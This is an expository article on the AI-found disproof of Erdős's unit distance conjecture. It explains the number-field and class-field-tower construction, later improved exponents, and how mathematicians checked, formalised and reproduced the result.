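The class number must not cancel this growth. It is at most the absolute value of the field's discriminant, a whole number that measures how sparsely the integers of the field lie in space. The root discriminant is that absolute value raised to the power 1/(2f). If the root discriminant is at most r, the class number is at most r^(2f), and the parameters become

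u = (k + 1)/r², v = r/2, δ = p^(−2k).

The condition u > 36v/π then becomes k + 1 > 18r³/π. With r and p fixed, we can satisfy this by choosing k large enough. The proof therefore needs CM fields of ever larger degree in which the same prime p splits completely and r stays bounded, and such fields exist.

Raising k further increases the log k in the numerator of the gain in the exponent, but it also increases the log(1/δ²) in the denominator, which grows faster, in proportion to k. With these estimates, the exponent stays below 1 + 1/r³ for every k.

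Will Sawin came up with the idea of using a single prime after he read the model's proof. The original proof sets every k_j to 1 and uses t ordinary primes, which gives 2^(tf) ideals. If the class number is at most H^f, the number of steps grows exponentially in f when 2^t exceeds H.

### Tao's version without ideals

In his post on What's new, Tao explains the mechanism with as little algebraic number theory as he can, beginning with a rough count. The count uses t ordinary primes, all of size about T, with product m, and a field of degree d. If each prime splits completely, the field has dt/2 mirror-image pairs of primes, and choosing one prime from each pair should give about 2^(dt/2) numbers w with w · w̄ = m. These numbers have size about √m in every embedding, so the point set should contain all integers of the field up to that size, of which there are about m^(d/2), or T^(dt/2).

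Each point then has about 2^(dt/2) neighbours, which gives roughly n^(1 + log 2/log T) unit-distance pairs. The exponent does not depend on the degree d, so it stays above 1 by a fixed amount if T stays bounded as n grows. If the degree is fixed, n can grow only by using more primes, and the largest of t different primes must be at least about t log t. This makes log T comparable to log log n and gives Erdős's rate. If the primes are fixed and the degree grows instead, T stays constant.

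Taken literally, the rough count is too high. With the single prime 5, it would give an exponent of about 1.43, above the proven upper bound of 4/3. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning contains a similar calculation for a field in which 2 splits completely. That calculation seems to give close to n² pairs, and is followed by the sentence "That cannot be right." The rough count ignores the failure of unique factorisation and the sparseness of the field's integers. Each can reduce the estimate by a factor exponential in d, so the gain from the primes has to exceed these losses.

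To handle these losses, Tao replaces the equation w · w̄ = m with the weaker requirement that w · w̄ be divisible by m. For example, a Gaussian integer w = a + bi has w · w̄ = a² + b². If a leaves the same remainder as 2b on division by 5, then a² + b² leaves the same remainder as 5b², so it is divisible by 5. The points a + bi with this property form a lattice with one fifth of the density of the Gaussian integers. Any plane lattice of that density has a non-zero point whose squared length is at most about 5.8. Here the squared length is a multiple of 5, so it must be exactly 5, as it is for 2 + i. Using −2b instead of 2b gives a second lattice, which contains 1 + 2i. With k primes there are 2^k combinations of conditions, and for each one the same argument finds a number with w · w̄ = m, without any factorisation.

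In a larger field, each prime gives at least 2^(d/4) such lattices in Tao's version, even if it does not split completely. By a theorem of Minkowski, each combined lattice contains a short non-zero point w. The product w · w̄ equals a·m for some small integer a of the field, where a need not be 1. Since a can take only a limited number of values, many of these points share the same a by the pigeonhole principle. Dividing those points by the square root of a·m turns them into steps of length 1. The number of possible values of a replaces the class number in this argument.

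Tao does this for the fields Alpöge used, which contain i and the square roots of g primes. The losses stay small compared with the gain as long as g log g is much smaller than t. If g is a small multiple of t/log t, then log t is comparable to log log log n, and the resulting bound lies between the grid's and the one in OpenAI's theorem.

| Construction | number of primes | degree of the field | unit-distance pairs |
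|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | grows | fixed | n^(1 + c/log log n) |
| square roots of many primes | grows | grows much faster | n^(1 + c/log log log n) |
| OpenAI's fields | fixed | grows | n^(1 + c) |

The constant c differs from row to row. Tao borrows two terms from a paper by Cosmin Pohoata, "horizontal amplification" for adding primes and "vertical amplification" for raising the degree. Vertical amplification requires a constraint on the field. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem (2026)* describes this constraint as keeping the surrounding lattice from overwhelming the gain. Adjoining the square roots of many primes makes the root discriminant grow with g, so t must grow too, and the gain in the exponent slowly disappears.

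## The number fields that make the count large enough

Replacing Q(i) with any other fixed CM field K, while the window grows with n, gives the same rate as the grid. Will Sawin's calculation in the collection by Alon and colleagues shows why.

### One field and a growing window

The norm of an ideal is the number of remainders that division by it can leave. In the Gaussian integers, for example, the ideal of multiples of 2 + i has norm 5. Let F be the real field inside K, and take all the prime ideals of F that split in K and have norm below X. Each splits into two mirror-image factors, so choosing one factor from each of s such ideals gives 2^s candidate steps. The number of points n has to be roughly the product of the norms. The class number reduces the number of steps, but it is constant in a fixed field, so it doesn't affect the growth rate as n increases.

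By the prime number theorem for ideals, every number field, whatever its degree, has about X/log X prime ideals of norm below X. About half of those in F split in K. So s is about X/(2 log X) and log n is about X/2, which makes the number of steps about n^(log 2/log log n). This is the same rate as the grid's, and it doesn't depend on K.

A higher degree both helps and hurts. If K has degree 8 and is Galois, meaning that it contains every root of the polynomial that generates it, then a prime that splits completely in K supplies eight prime ideals, but only one prime in eight splits completely. Sawin also looked at the smaller terms in the theorem, but they oscillate, favouring different fields for different values of X, so they give no reason to try a sequence of fields.

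Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine commentators, had briefly looked for a counterexample. At Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he tried a varying family of fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

However, the cancellation holds only when X is large compared with the field. For X = 101, the estimate X/log X is about 22, but there are fields of arbitrarily high degree in which 101 splits completely, and such a field of degree 2f has 2f prime ideals of norm 101. The counterexample uses this by fixing the primes and the window and letting the degree grow. When Timothy Gowers asked what hint would have helped an expert most, Sawin suggested increasing the degree while using prime ideals of bounded norm.

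### What the fields must have in common

The counting lemmas need CM fields K = L(i), where L is a field of degree f whose embeddings are all real. As f tends to infinity, the root discriminant of K has to stay below some fixed number r, and the same prime p has to split completely in every K.

Fields of high degree are easy to find, but their root discriminants usually grow with the degree. Adding a root of unity of order 2^k to the rationals gives a field whose degree and root discriminant are both 2^(k−1). Adding the square roots of more and more primes also makes the root discriminant grow.

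We need the bound on the root discriminant to limit the class number. Minkowski proved that every ideal class contains an ideal whose norm is at most the square root of the absolute value of the discriminant, so the class number is at most the number of ideals up to that norm. His bound is a little sharper for imaginary quadratic fields, and for the field with √−5 it is about 2.8. This field has one ideal of norm 1 and one of norm 2, so its class number is at most 2, which is the actual value.

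In a field of degree N and root discriminant r, Minkowski's bound is at most r^(N/2). The number of ideals of norm m is at most the number of ways to write m as an ordered product of N whole numbers. *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* sums these counts over all m below the bound and gets at most C^N, where C depends only on r. The class number therefore grows at most exponentially with the degree, so a high enough fixed power of the prime ideals outweighs it. If r grew with the degree, no fixed power would be enough.

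To satisfy the splitting condition, the proof fixes the prime first and then builds fields in which it splits. In his post on What's new, Terence Tao points out that choosing the fields first and then looking for small primes that split in them leads to difficult questions about the error terms in theorems on the distribution of primes, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

### Class field towers

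A prime ramifies in a number field if its factorisation into prime ideals contains a repeated factor. For example, 2 ramifies in the Gaussian integers because it equals −i(1 + i)². The primes that ramify are exactly those that divide the discriminant. One field is unramified over another if no prime ideal of the smaller field acquires a repeated factor in the larger one and no real embedding becomes complex. The two fields then have the same root discriminant.

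The field with √−5 has discriminant −20, so its root discriminant is √20, or about 4.47. Adding i gives a field of degree 4 with discriminant 400, so its root discriminant is the fourth root of 400, which is also √20. The prime 2 ramifies when we add i to the rationals, but it has already ramified in the field with √−5, and adding i there causes no further ramification.

Class field theory, the branch of number theory that describes extensions with commuting symmetries, shows that every number field has a largest unramified extension of this kind. Its degree over the field equals the class number, so it is larger than the field itself whenever the class number is above 1. The field with √−5 has class number 2, and adding i gives its largest such extension. Repeating the step gives a class field tower. In this example the tower stops after one step, because the new field has class number 1.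 A tower that never stops contains fields of arbitrarily high degree that all have the same root discriminant. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 that such infinite towers exist.

The towers in the simplified proof start from the rationals, have degrees that are powers of 2, and allow only a fixed list of odd primes to ramify. In such a tower, an odd prime q multiplies the root discriminant by less than q, no matter how high the degree becomes. The fields generated by roots of unity of order 2^k also have degrees that are powers of 2, but their ramified prime is 2, and its contribution to the root discriminant grows without limit as k increases.

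### When a tower never stops

The symmetries of a field extension form its Galois group. For Q(i) over the rationals, the group consists of the identity and complex conjugation. The Galois fields in a tower correspond to finite quotients of one large group, so the tower is infinite exactly when this group is infinite.

We usually can't write the group down, but theorems of Shafarevich bound two numbers that describe it. One is d, the smallest number of elements that generate the group. The other is r(G), the number of relations, or equations between the generators, needed to define it. If every finite quotient has an order that is a power of the same prime, the Golod–Shafarevich criterion applies:

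If d ≥ 1 and r(G) ≤ d²/4, the group is infinite.

Sawin credits this form of the criterion to Gaschütz and Vinberg.

The idea behind it is to count words. In a simplified version, we attach an algebra to the group and let a_n be the number of independent words of length n in the d generators. Without relations there would be d^n of them. Adding one generator to each word of length n − 1 gives d · a_(n−1) candidates. A relation has length at least 2, so it can remove at most a_(n−2) of these. This gives

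a_n ≥ d · a_(n−1) − r(G) · a_(n−2).

With five generators and six relations, the lower bounds are 1, 5, 19, 65 and 211, roughly tripling at each step. There is no limit to the number of words, so the group is infinite.

By contrast, the group with two commuting generators of order 2 has only four elements. It needs three relations, one for each generator's square and one to make the generators commute. The counts are 1, 2 and 1, then zero. With five commuting generators of order 2, the group has 32 elements and needs 15 relations, far more than the limit of 6.25. A group with many generators can be finite only if it has a great many relations.

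### The cost of a split prime

For a prime p that does not ramify, the Frobenius element is a symmetry that acts like raising to the p-th power modulo a prime ideal above p. In the Gaussian integers, i^7 = −i, so the Frobenius element of 7 is complex conjugation. Since i^5 = i, the Frobenius element of 5 is the identity. A prime splits completely exactly when its Frobenius element is the identity, so 5 splits in the Gaussian integers and 7 does not.

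We can make p split completely throughout a tower by setting the Frobenius element of p equal to the identity. This adds one relation to the tower's Galois group, and the new group belongs to a smaller tower, which consists of the fields in the old tower where p splits completely. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna call this technique cutting in *Cutting towers of number fields* (2019). If the new group still passes the Golod–Shafarevich test, the smaller tower is also infinite.

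If the Frobenius element could serve as one of the generators, setting it to the identity would reduce d and so lower the limit d²/4. For towers over the rationals with degrees that are powers of 2, we can identify the generators from the square roots in the tower, so it is enough to choose a prime p that splits in the field generated by those square roots.

### Six ramified primes and 101

Alon and colleagues work out one example in full. They allow the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 to ramify and keep only fields whose embeddings are all real. The tower then contains √5, √13 and √17. It doesn't contain √3, √7 or √11, because adding any of these to the rationals would make 2 ramify. But it does contain √21 and √33, and therefore √77. Five of these six square roots are independent, so the group has five generators, and by Shafarevich's bound it has at most five relations.

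Next, they look for a prime that splits in the field generated by these five square roots and i. A prime p splits when we add √m to the rationals if m leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p. For p = 101 all six numbers pass:

| m | −1 | 5 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a number whose square leaves the same remainder as m | 10 | 45 | 35 | 44 | 18 | 29 |

For instance, 45² = 2025 = 20 · 101 + 5. Only one prime in 64 passes all six tests, and 101 is the smallest.

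Requiring 101 to split completely adds one relation. The group still has five generators and now has at most six relations, fewer than the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite. Adding i to its fields gives CM fields of arbitrarily high degree in which 101 splits completely.

The choice of primes leaves little room to spare. Adding a second split prime would bring the number of relations to seven, and this form of the test would no longer apply. Dropping 17 from the list of ramified primes would leave four generators and up to five relations, when the limit is four.

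The root discriminant of every real field in the tower is at most 3 · 5 · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 = 255,255. Adding i at most doubles it, so we can take r = 510,510.

### Why the exponent is so close to 1

Alon and colleagues use the same power k for every pair of prime ideals above 101. The lemmas require k + 1 to exceed 18r³/π, and they take the smallest k that works, which is about 7.6 × 10^17. All the steps then have a common denominator of 101^(2k), a number with about 3 × 10^18 digits. The resulting growth exponent is at least

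1 + 6.24 × 10^(−38).

The excess over 1 is a fraction whose numerator is the logarithm of the factor by which k + 1 exceeds the threshold. Since k is the smallest possible integer, this logarithm is only about 8.8 × 10^(−19). The denominator is close to 4k log 101, or about 1.4 × 10^19.

The excess is this small largely because of the choice of k. Making k about 2.7 times as large, with the same fields and lemmas, would raise the excess to about 2.6 × 10^(−20). The rest of the smallness comes mainly from r, because the threshold for k grows with r³ and both r and the bound on the class number are crude. Any positive excess was enough for the disproof. Larger exponents, starting with Sawin's 1.014, come from sharper estimates and a better choice of fields.

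With the original choice of k, the guarantee is not useful until the degree is enormous. Each increase of f by 1 multiplies the ratio of the lower bound on pairs to the upper bound on points by only 1 + 8.8 × 10^(−19). The lower bound on pairs reaches the upper bound on points when f is about 8 × 10^17, and by then the upper bound on points has about 5 × 10^36 digits.

### The model's original towers

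OpenAI's model used towers whose degrees over a starting field are powers of 3. The construction begins with ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, such as 7, 13 and 19. For each prime, there is exactly one cubic Galois field in which only that prime ramifies. Together, these cubic fields generate a field M of degree 3^ℓ.

M also contains a cubic field F in which all ℓ primes ramify, and M is unramified over F. If the primes are 7 and 13, F has discriminant 91², and M has degree 9 and discriminant 91^6, so both have root discriminant 91^(2/3), or about 20.2. The tower starts from F, and M guarantees that the tower's group has at least ℓ − 1 generators. The number of relations exceeds the number of generators by at most a constant.

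The model then makes t primes split, where t is about ℓ²/100. Each has three prime ideals in F, so it requires three relations instead of one. The total number of relations is still well below d²/4 when ℓ is large. The class number is at most H^f, where log H is at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ. The count succeeds when 2^t exceeds H, which happens once ℓ is large enough because t grows like ℓ². After that, ℓ stays fixed and only the degree grows.

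The towers over the rationals have the same quadratic growth. The table covers the case where at least one ramified prime leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, as in the example with 101.

| ramified primes | generators | limit on relations | split primes the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 6.25 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 21 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The simplified proof doesn't need this growth, because it gets its many choices from high powers of the prime ideals above a single prime. Alon and colleagues call the model's balancing act "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. The many-prime version, however, avoids the powers of 101 that make the denominator so large in the worked example.

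Sawin credits Victor Wang with suggesting the switch from powers of 3 to powers of 2. Alon and colleagues find it unclear why the model used powers of 3, though its answer mentions avoiding "dyadic infinite-prime issues". With powers of 3, the fields stay real without any extra condition. A real embedding can become complex only if the Galois group has an element of order 2, and a group whose order is a power of 3 has none.

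### Earlier work on towers

Number theorists had been building towers of this kind for decades. Pohoata (2026), in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem*, traces the method to Martinet and to Hajir and Maire. Much of this work tried to make the root discriminant as small as possible. Hajir and colleagues list the successive records for infinite towers, along with the lower limits that follow from the generalised Riemann hypothesis:

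| fields in the tower | Martinet, 1978 | Hajir and Maire, 2002 | Martin, 2006 | Hajir and colleagues | lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no real embeddings | 92.37 | 82.10 | | 78.43 | 44.76 |
| only real embeddings | 1,058.6 | 954.3 | 913.5 | 857.6 | 215.3 |

All of these are far below 510,510. But the record towers don't have to contain a split prime, and the fields without real embeddings don't have to be CM fields, so they can't simply replace the fields in the worked example.

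Hajir and colleagues also answered a question of Ihara by constructing infinite towers with bounded root discriminant in which infinitely many primes split completely. Each of these primes adds a relation, so their proof uses a finer version of the Golod–Shafarevich test that accounts for the length of the words in each relation. If the group is finite, the polynomial 1 − dt + r(G)t² must be positive for every t between 0 and 1. A relation that affects only words of length k or more adds t^k to this polynomial instead of t², which is very small when k is large.

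For the group in the example with 101, the polynomial is 1 − 5t + 6t², which equals −1/24 at t = 5/12. Further relations affecting only words of length at least 5, 6, 7 and so on would together add about 0.022 to this value. That is less than 1/24, or about 0.042, so the value stays negative and the group stays infinite. Chebotarev's density theorem supplies primes whose Frobenius elements give such relations. Infinitely many more primes can therefore split in the tower, even though the simpler test did not allow a second one.

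Assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, Hajir and colleagues show that in a tower with bounded root discriminant, the number of completely split primes up to X is at most of order √X log X. Their share of all primes up to X therefore tends to zero as X grows.

Others had used towers to build good lattices. Hendrik Lenstra used towers to construct error-correcting codes in 1986, and Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman used them for sphere packings in 1987. Both problems involve fitting many points into a high-dimensional space while keeping them apart, which the integers of fields with bounded root discriminant do well. Alon and colleagues point out that it is natural to look for high-dimensional lattices in both problems because they are high-dimensional by nature. The unit distance problem, by contrast, is about points in a plane.

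The model's answer calls its argument "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting" but does not name Hajir, Maire or Ramakrishna. OpenAI's edited paper credits them in a remark. Even so, Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine commentators, thinks the paper lacks appropriate references to closely related earlier ideas.

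## How the disproof was found, checked and reproduced

The disproof came from a test in which OpenAI ran a new model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether it could contribute to research. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or added a program for searching through proof strategies. The announcement does not give the number of problems in the collection or the model's results on the others.

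### The run

According to Gasarch's post on Computational Complexity, Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the result. The paper has no human authors. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* (21 May 2026) reports that the run took place about two weeks earlier and produced hundreds of pages. The prompt allowed for a proof or a disproof, so it did not direct the model towards a counterexample.

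Alon and colleagues write that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the published paper is an edited version of the model's answer. "One shot" refers to the successful run and doesn't indicate how often other runs would fail. After verifying the proof, OpenAI tested its models on the problem with varying amounts of computing time and published the success rates.

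### From upper bounds to number fields

OpenAI also published a rewritten summary of the model's chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces while it works on an answer. Because the summary is rewritten, it shows the order of the ideas better than the effort that went into each.

The OpenAI summary begins with possible loopholes in the question, such as placing several copies of a good point set side by side. This fails because the copies add points without increasing the number of unit-distance pairs per point. The summary then covers the known upper-bound methods, none of which gives a bound below n^(4/3).

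The first attempts at a counterexample appear on the second page. One amounts to repeatedly copying and shifting a set, which gives each point only log₂ n neighbours. Another uses the m-th roots of unity as steps. There are m of them, but the number of points grows exponentially with the degree of the field they generate, and m exceeds that degree by at most a factor of order log log m. Each point therefore has only slightly more than log n neighbours, far fewer than in the grid.

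After these failures, the summary returns to upper bounds. Guth and Katz's work on distinct distances gives an upper bound of about n^(3/2) · √(log n), which is weaker than the 1984 bound. Point sets over finite fields can reach about n^(4/3), but they don't carry over to the real plane.

Number fields become a serious candidate on the sixth page. Any finite point set can be replaced by one whose coordinates are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, without losing any unit distances. The degree of these coordinates may be enormous, which looks like an obstacle to proving an upper bound, but the text then suggests that the degree is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

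This was not yet the solution. The same page contains the objection that the discriminant could cancel the extra choices gained when a prime splits into many ideals. But the model had no quick theorem showing that the Gaussian integers were optimal among all number fields, so it left the possibility open while it tried other approaches.

Arul Shankar places the crucial idea in a later paragraph, which begins "Suppose optimistically that". He writes that the model closed in on the proof quite methodically after that. He also found that a significant majority of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample. He suggests that the model succeeded through some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. We can't determine from one successful run how much each of these mattered.

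### Checking by mathematicians

Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the theory of infinite class field towers. He had little experience with the unit distance problem, but he soon convinced himself that the solution was correct. Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had never come across the problem. Checking the proof mostly required expertise from outside the field in which the problem had been studied for eighty years.

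The nine mathematicians then wrote their own shorter proof. Victor Wang notes that it takes only a few pages for a reader with one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory, and he thinks this made the checking relatively smooth. He adds that people might have been less willing to go through the details of a somewhat longer argument. Thomas Bloom stresses that the AI's original proof was completely valid, but that researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere improved it significantly.

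Wood warns against drawing general conclusions from a case that went well, because readers of the result do not see all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one, and thinks mathematicians are not prepared enough for this.

### Formal proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a longtime advocate of Lean, immediately asked whether anyone had formalised the counterexample. Nobody had, he recounts in the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Less than a week later, on 26 May, the company Logical Intelligence told him that its system had formalised it.

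Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) gives the length of the finished version as 33,087 lines. The company had started with about 30 unproved assumptions and reduced them to two, the Golod–Shafarevich inequality and Shafarevich's bound on the number of relations, which together imply that the tower is infinite. The computer had therefore checked that the disproof follows from these two theorems, but had not checked the theorems themselves.

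Lean cannot check whether an assumed theorem matches its textbook statement, and a false assumption could make the whole formal proof worthless. Buzzard found errors in the first version's statements of the two theorems, and the system corrected them in a second round.

To remove the assumptions, someone had to formalise large parts of global class field theory, whose known proofs run to more than 100 pages. Buzzard had considered this a fantasy in 2025. On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formal proof that assumed only the axioms of mathematics. He had guided the company's new model, Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines of code in three weeks. Lean's mathematical library has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. Buzzard ran the code and confirmed that it contained proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory.

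Morrison's challenge on the Lean website asks for a formal proof of the fixed-power result. Earlier that month, it was still labelled "Not yet solved". In *Erdos90*, plby's public code repository now has the model's original formal proof in one folder and essentially the challenge submission in another.

The formal version of Alpöge's proof, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, dates from 11 June and also needs no extra assumptions. AI systems from Anthropic, Harmonic and OpenAI produced it together in one working day. It refutes only the sharp form, so it does not meet Morrison's challenge.

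### Reproductions by other systems

Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) report in *Stellar Colosseum* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro independently rediscovered the strategy. The model had no internet access, so it could not look up OpenAI's proof during the run. It produced a 22-page draft after 15 rounds of exploration.

Unlike OpenAI's model, Gemini worked inside an elaborate program, called Colosseum. The program generates many possible strategies and has other instances of the model look for errors in them. It then merges small random groups of proposals, keeping the criticisms attached. In one configuration, it turns 128 proposals into 64, with five going into each merger. Once a strategy is concrete enough, the program divides the proof into sections that separate instances can work on in parallel. If the finished proof fails a check, the program either repairs the affected sections or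 returns to exploration.

Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos, which led to the weaker bound with log log log n, also reportedly produced OpenAI's solution. The Decoder reports that Mythos often took a different route. The test used isolated instances of Mythos in a system that Anthropic had built after AI solved another Erdős problem, number 1196.

Neither reproduction is as strong a test as the original run, because the people who chose this problem already knew from OpenAI's announcement that a model could solve it. The reproductions do show that models from more than one company could find the idea.

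### Why people had missed it

Bloom thinks that a mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once to find the counterexample:

1. spend significant time on the conjecture;
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős believed it;
3. expect enough from other number fields to explore them at length;
4. know enough class field theory to see that existing theorems supply the required towers.

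Many people met the first condition. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Far fewer people met the second condition, and few of them would also have met the fourth.

Jacob Tsimerman probably came closest when he tried using fields of bounded degree. He was put off letting the degree grow because many choices have to fit together, such as the size of the primes, the size of the window and how much splitting to require. More splitting gives more steps but makes the fields harder to construct. He worked on the problem only briefly, which suggests that mathematicians lacked time and confidence as much as knowledge. He thinks AI may have an edge because it can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed.

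Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have succeeded in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. This is plausible, but the team in her scenario would already know to look for a counterexample rather than a proof. She acknowledges that without the AI's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to assemble such a team.

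Litt thinks that, more generally, the incentives to specialise have prevented some good work in mathematics, because researchers can become attached to a wrong belief or lack the tools of a neighbouring field. He notes that the best autonomous AI results so far have come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply.

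Buzzard heard a harsher version of this explanation in July, after Sol had found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck. A colleague told him that the ease of finding it just showed that people had not spent enough time on the question. Buzzard had once worked hard on it for a week, but he did not tell the colleague.

### A disproof and a proof

Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it. To make the difference more precise, he measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits, an expert without them could try all 2^k possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof with the right hints.

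The first hint would be to look for a counterexample. That is nominally one bit of information, but Gowers counts it as more because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. The next step, generalising the Gaussian integers, is standard. Gowers thinks the whole list of hints is fairly short, even with Sawin's suggestion about fields of increasing degree. Guth and Katz's proof of the distinct distances conjecture would have needed a much longer list, since it relied on several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem.

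Gowers calls this speculation and does not use it to play down the result. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". He also expects AI to solve many problems that will be harder to dismiss as easier than they looked.

He had found it easier to imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky, though he does not claim this happened. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* gives the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was hard to find but quick to check, as an example of one found by search. It classes the unit distance disproof instead as a new application of known techniques. That fits the chain of thought better, since the model had to build an argument about infinitely many fields.

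Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better. He says they have learned that number theory is much more relevant to such questions than they suspected, and that the number theory involved can be very deep. He expects algebraic number theorists to look closely at other open problems in discrete geometry. He moderates his answer because the proof combines existing tools, which is much the same reason that Gowers's list of hints is short.

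Wood's complaint about missing citations also stems from this reliance on existing work. She says that if a person had written the paper without citing closely related work, mathematicians would assume that the author did not know that work and had found the ideas independently. That assumption does not fit a model that is "in some sense 'familiar'" with all the previous work. Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had considered that an AI might use their papers to obtain headline results, possibly with large financial consequences. Wood wants mathematicians to agree on citation rules before papers with AI-suggested ideas become common.

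## The best known lower bounds on the growth exponent

The simplified proof gives an exponent of 1 + 6.24 × 10^(−38), far below what the method can reach. By tightening every step of the argument, Will Sawin proved that there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^1.014114/C unit-distance pairs, where C is a constant. On 21 May, the day after OpenAI's announcement, other people chose better values for the parameters in his formula and more than doubled the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1.

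### Smaller denominators and fewer classes

In the simplified proof, every step is a quotient α/ᾱ, and the division squares the denominator. Sawin avoids this by looking for many elements β with the same squared length a and dividing them all by √a to get steps of length 1. These elements only have to lie in one fractional ideal (an ideal divided by a fixed number), not in the ring of integers, and he uses that ideal as the lattice instead.

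The pigeonhole principle alone produces elements whose squared lengths agree up to a unit of the real field F. Multiplying an element β by a unit of F multiplies its squared length by the square of that unit, so a discrepancy that is the square of a unit is easy to remove. If we treat units that differ by such a square as the same type, there are at most 2^f types, where f is the degree of F. Keeping only the elements of the most common type therefore reduces their number by a factor of at most 2^f.

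In return, the point sets in Sawin's proof are much smaller. If a prime p splits completely and we use its k-th power, p adds about kf log p to his bound on log n, compared with about 4kf log p in the simplified proof.

The loss to the class number is also smaller. The ideals to be sorted all have the same product with their mirror images, so they lie in a part of the class group whose size is essentially the relative class number, the class number of K divided by that of F. Sawin bounds this number with a theorem of Stéphane Louboutin instead of Minkowski's bound. For the fields he uses, the resulting bound grows by a factor of about 52,000 each time f increases by 1. The estimate in the simplified proof, which bounds the class number by the discriminant, would grow by a factor of 2.6 × 10^16.

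### Primes that do not split completely

Sawin thinks the original proof also weakened its bound considerably by using only primes that split completely. Such primes become rare as the number of ramified primes grows. With 13 ramified primes, only about one prime in 8,192 splits completely in the field generated by their square roots, so the smallest such prime is usually large.

Sawin allows the prime ideals of F above p to have norm p² instead of p. There are then half as many of them, which halves the gain from p. The product of their norms stays the same, so p adds no more to the number of points than before.

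In the tower's Galois group, this means setting the square of a Frobenius element, rather than the element itself, equal to the identity. Each of these conditions still adds a relation, but it never removes a generator, whichever prime we choose, because every symmetry of a field generated by square roots already gives the identity when applied twice. The proof therefore no longer needs a prime like 101 that passes six tests at once. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had also used this device.

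Each prime ideal of F above p must still split into a mirror-image pair when we add i. This always happens if p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. The prime 7 leaves remainder 3, and −1 is not a square modulo 7. But −1 is a square among the 49 remainders modulo a prime ideal of norm 49, so that ideal splits. Primes such as 3, 7 and 11, which add nothing to Erdős's grid, can therefore contribute here.

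Let P be the product of the ramified primes, and suppose that an odd number of them leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Sawin also changes the starting field of the tower, from the rationals to the rationals with √P added, and allows no further ramification. Each ramified prime q contributes a factor of √q to the root discriminant, compared with up to almost q in the towers over the rationals. Every field in the new tower has root discriminant √(4P), and adding i does not change it. For the six ramified primes in the example with 101, the root discriminant would be about 1,010 instead of 510,510.

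### The formula and Sawin's numbers

Let δ be the excess of the exponent over 1. The formula for δ depends on four choices:

- T, the set of ramified primes, whose product is P;
- S, the set of auxiliary primes, which supply the steps;
- k_p, the power used for each prime p in S;
- R, the radius of the window, measured in steps.

The number e_p is 2 if p is 2 or belongs to T, and 1 otherwise. Then δ = N/D, where

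N = log(1 − 1/R) + ½ log(2π) − ½ + Σ log(k_p + 1)/(4e_p) − ⅛ log(4P) − ½ log log √(4P)

D = log(1 + 2R · Π p^(k_p/(2e_p)))

and the sum Σ and the product Π run over the primes in S.

Each time f increases by 1, the guaranteed number of unit-distance pairs per point grows by a factor of e^(2N), and the upper bound on the number of points by a factor of e^(2D). The first term of N is the loss at the edge of the window. The sum counts the choices of prime ideals, and the terms with P come from the bound on the relative class number.

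Sawin takes T to be the first 13 odd primes, from 3 to 43. His 22 auxiliary primes are the ten primes from 2 to 29, followed by 47, 71, 79, 97, 101, 107, 109, 139, 151, 163, 167 and 179. The first ten ramify in the field with √P, and the other twelve are inert, meaning they stay prime there. None of the 22 splits into two prime ideals in that field, so each adds one relation to the tower's group instead of two.

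The group has at least 12 generators, one fewer than the number of ramified primes. For the tower to be infinite, it is enough that

(ramified primes) + (auxiliary primes) + (auxiliary primes that split) + 1 ≤ (ramified primes − 1)²/4.

Here the left side is 13 + 22 + 0 + 1 = 36 and the right side is 12²/4 = 36, so no other auxiliary prime can be added.

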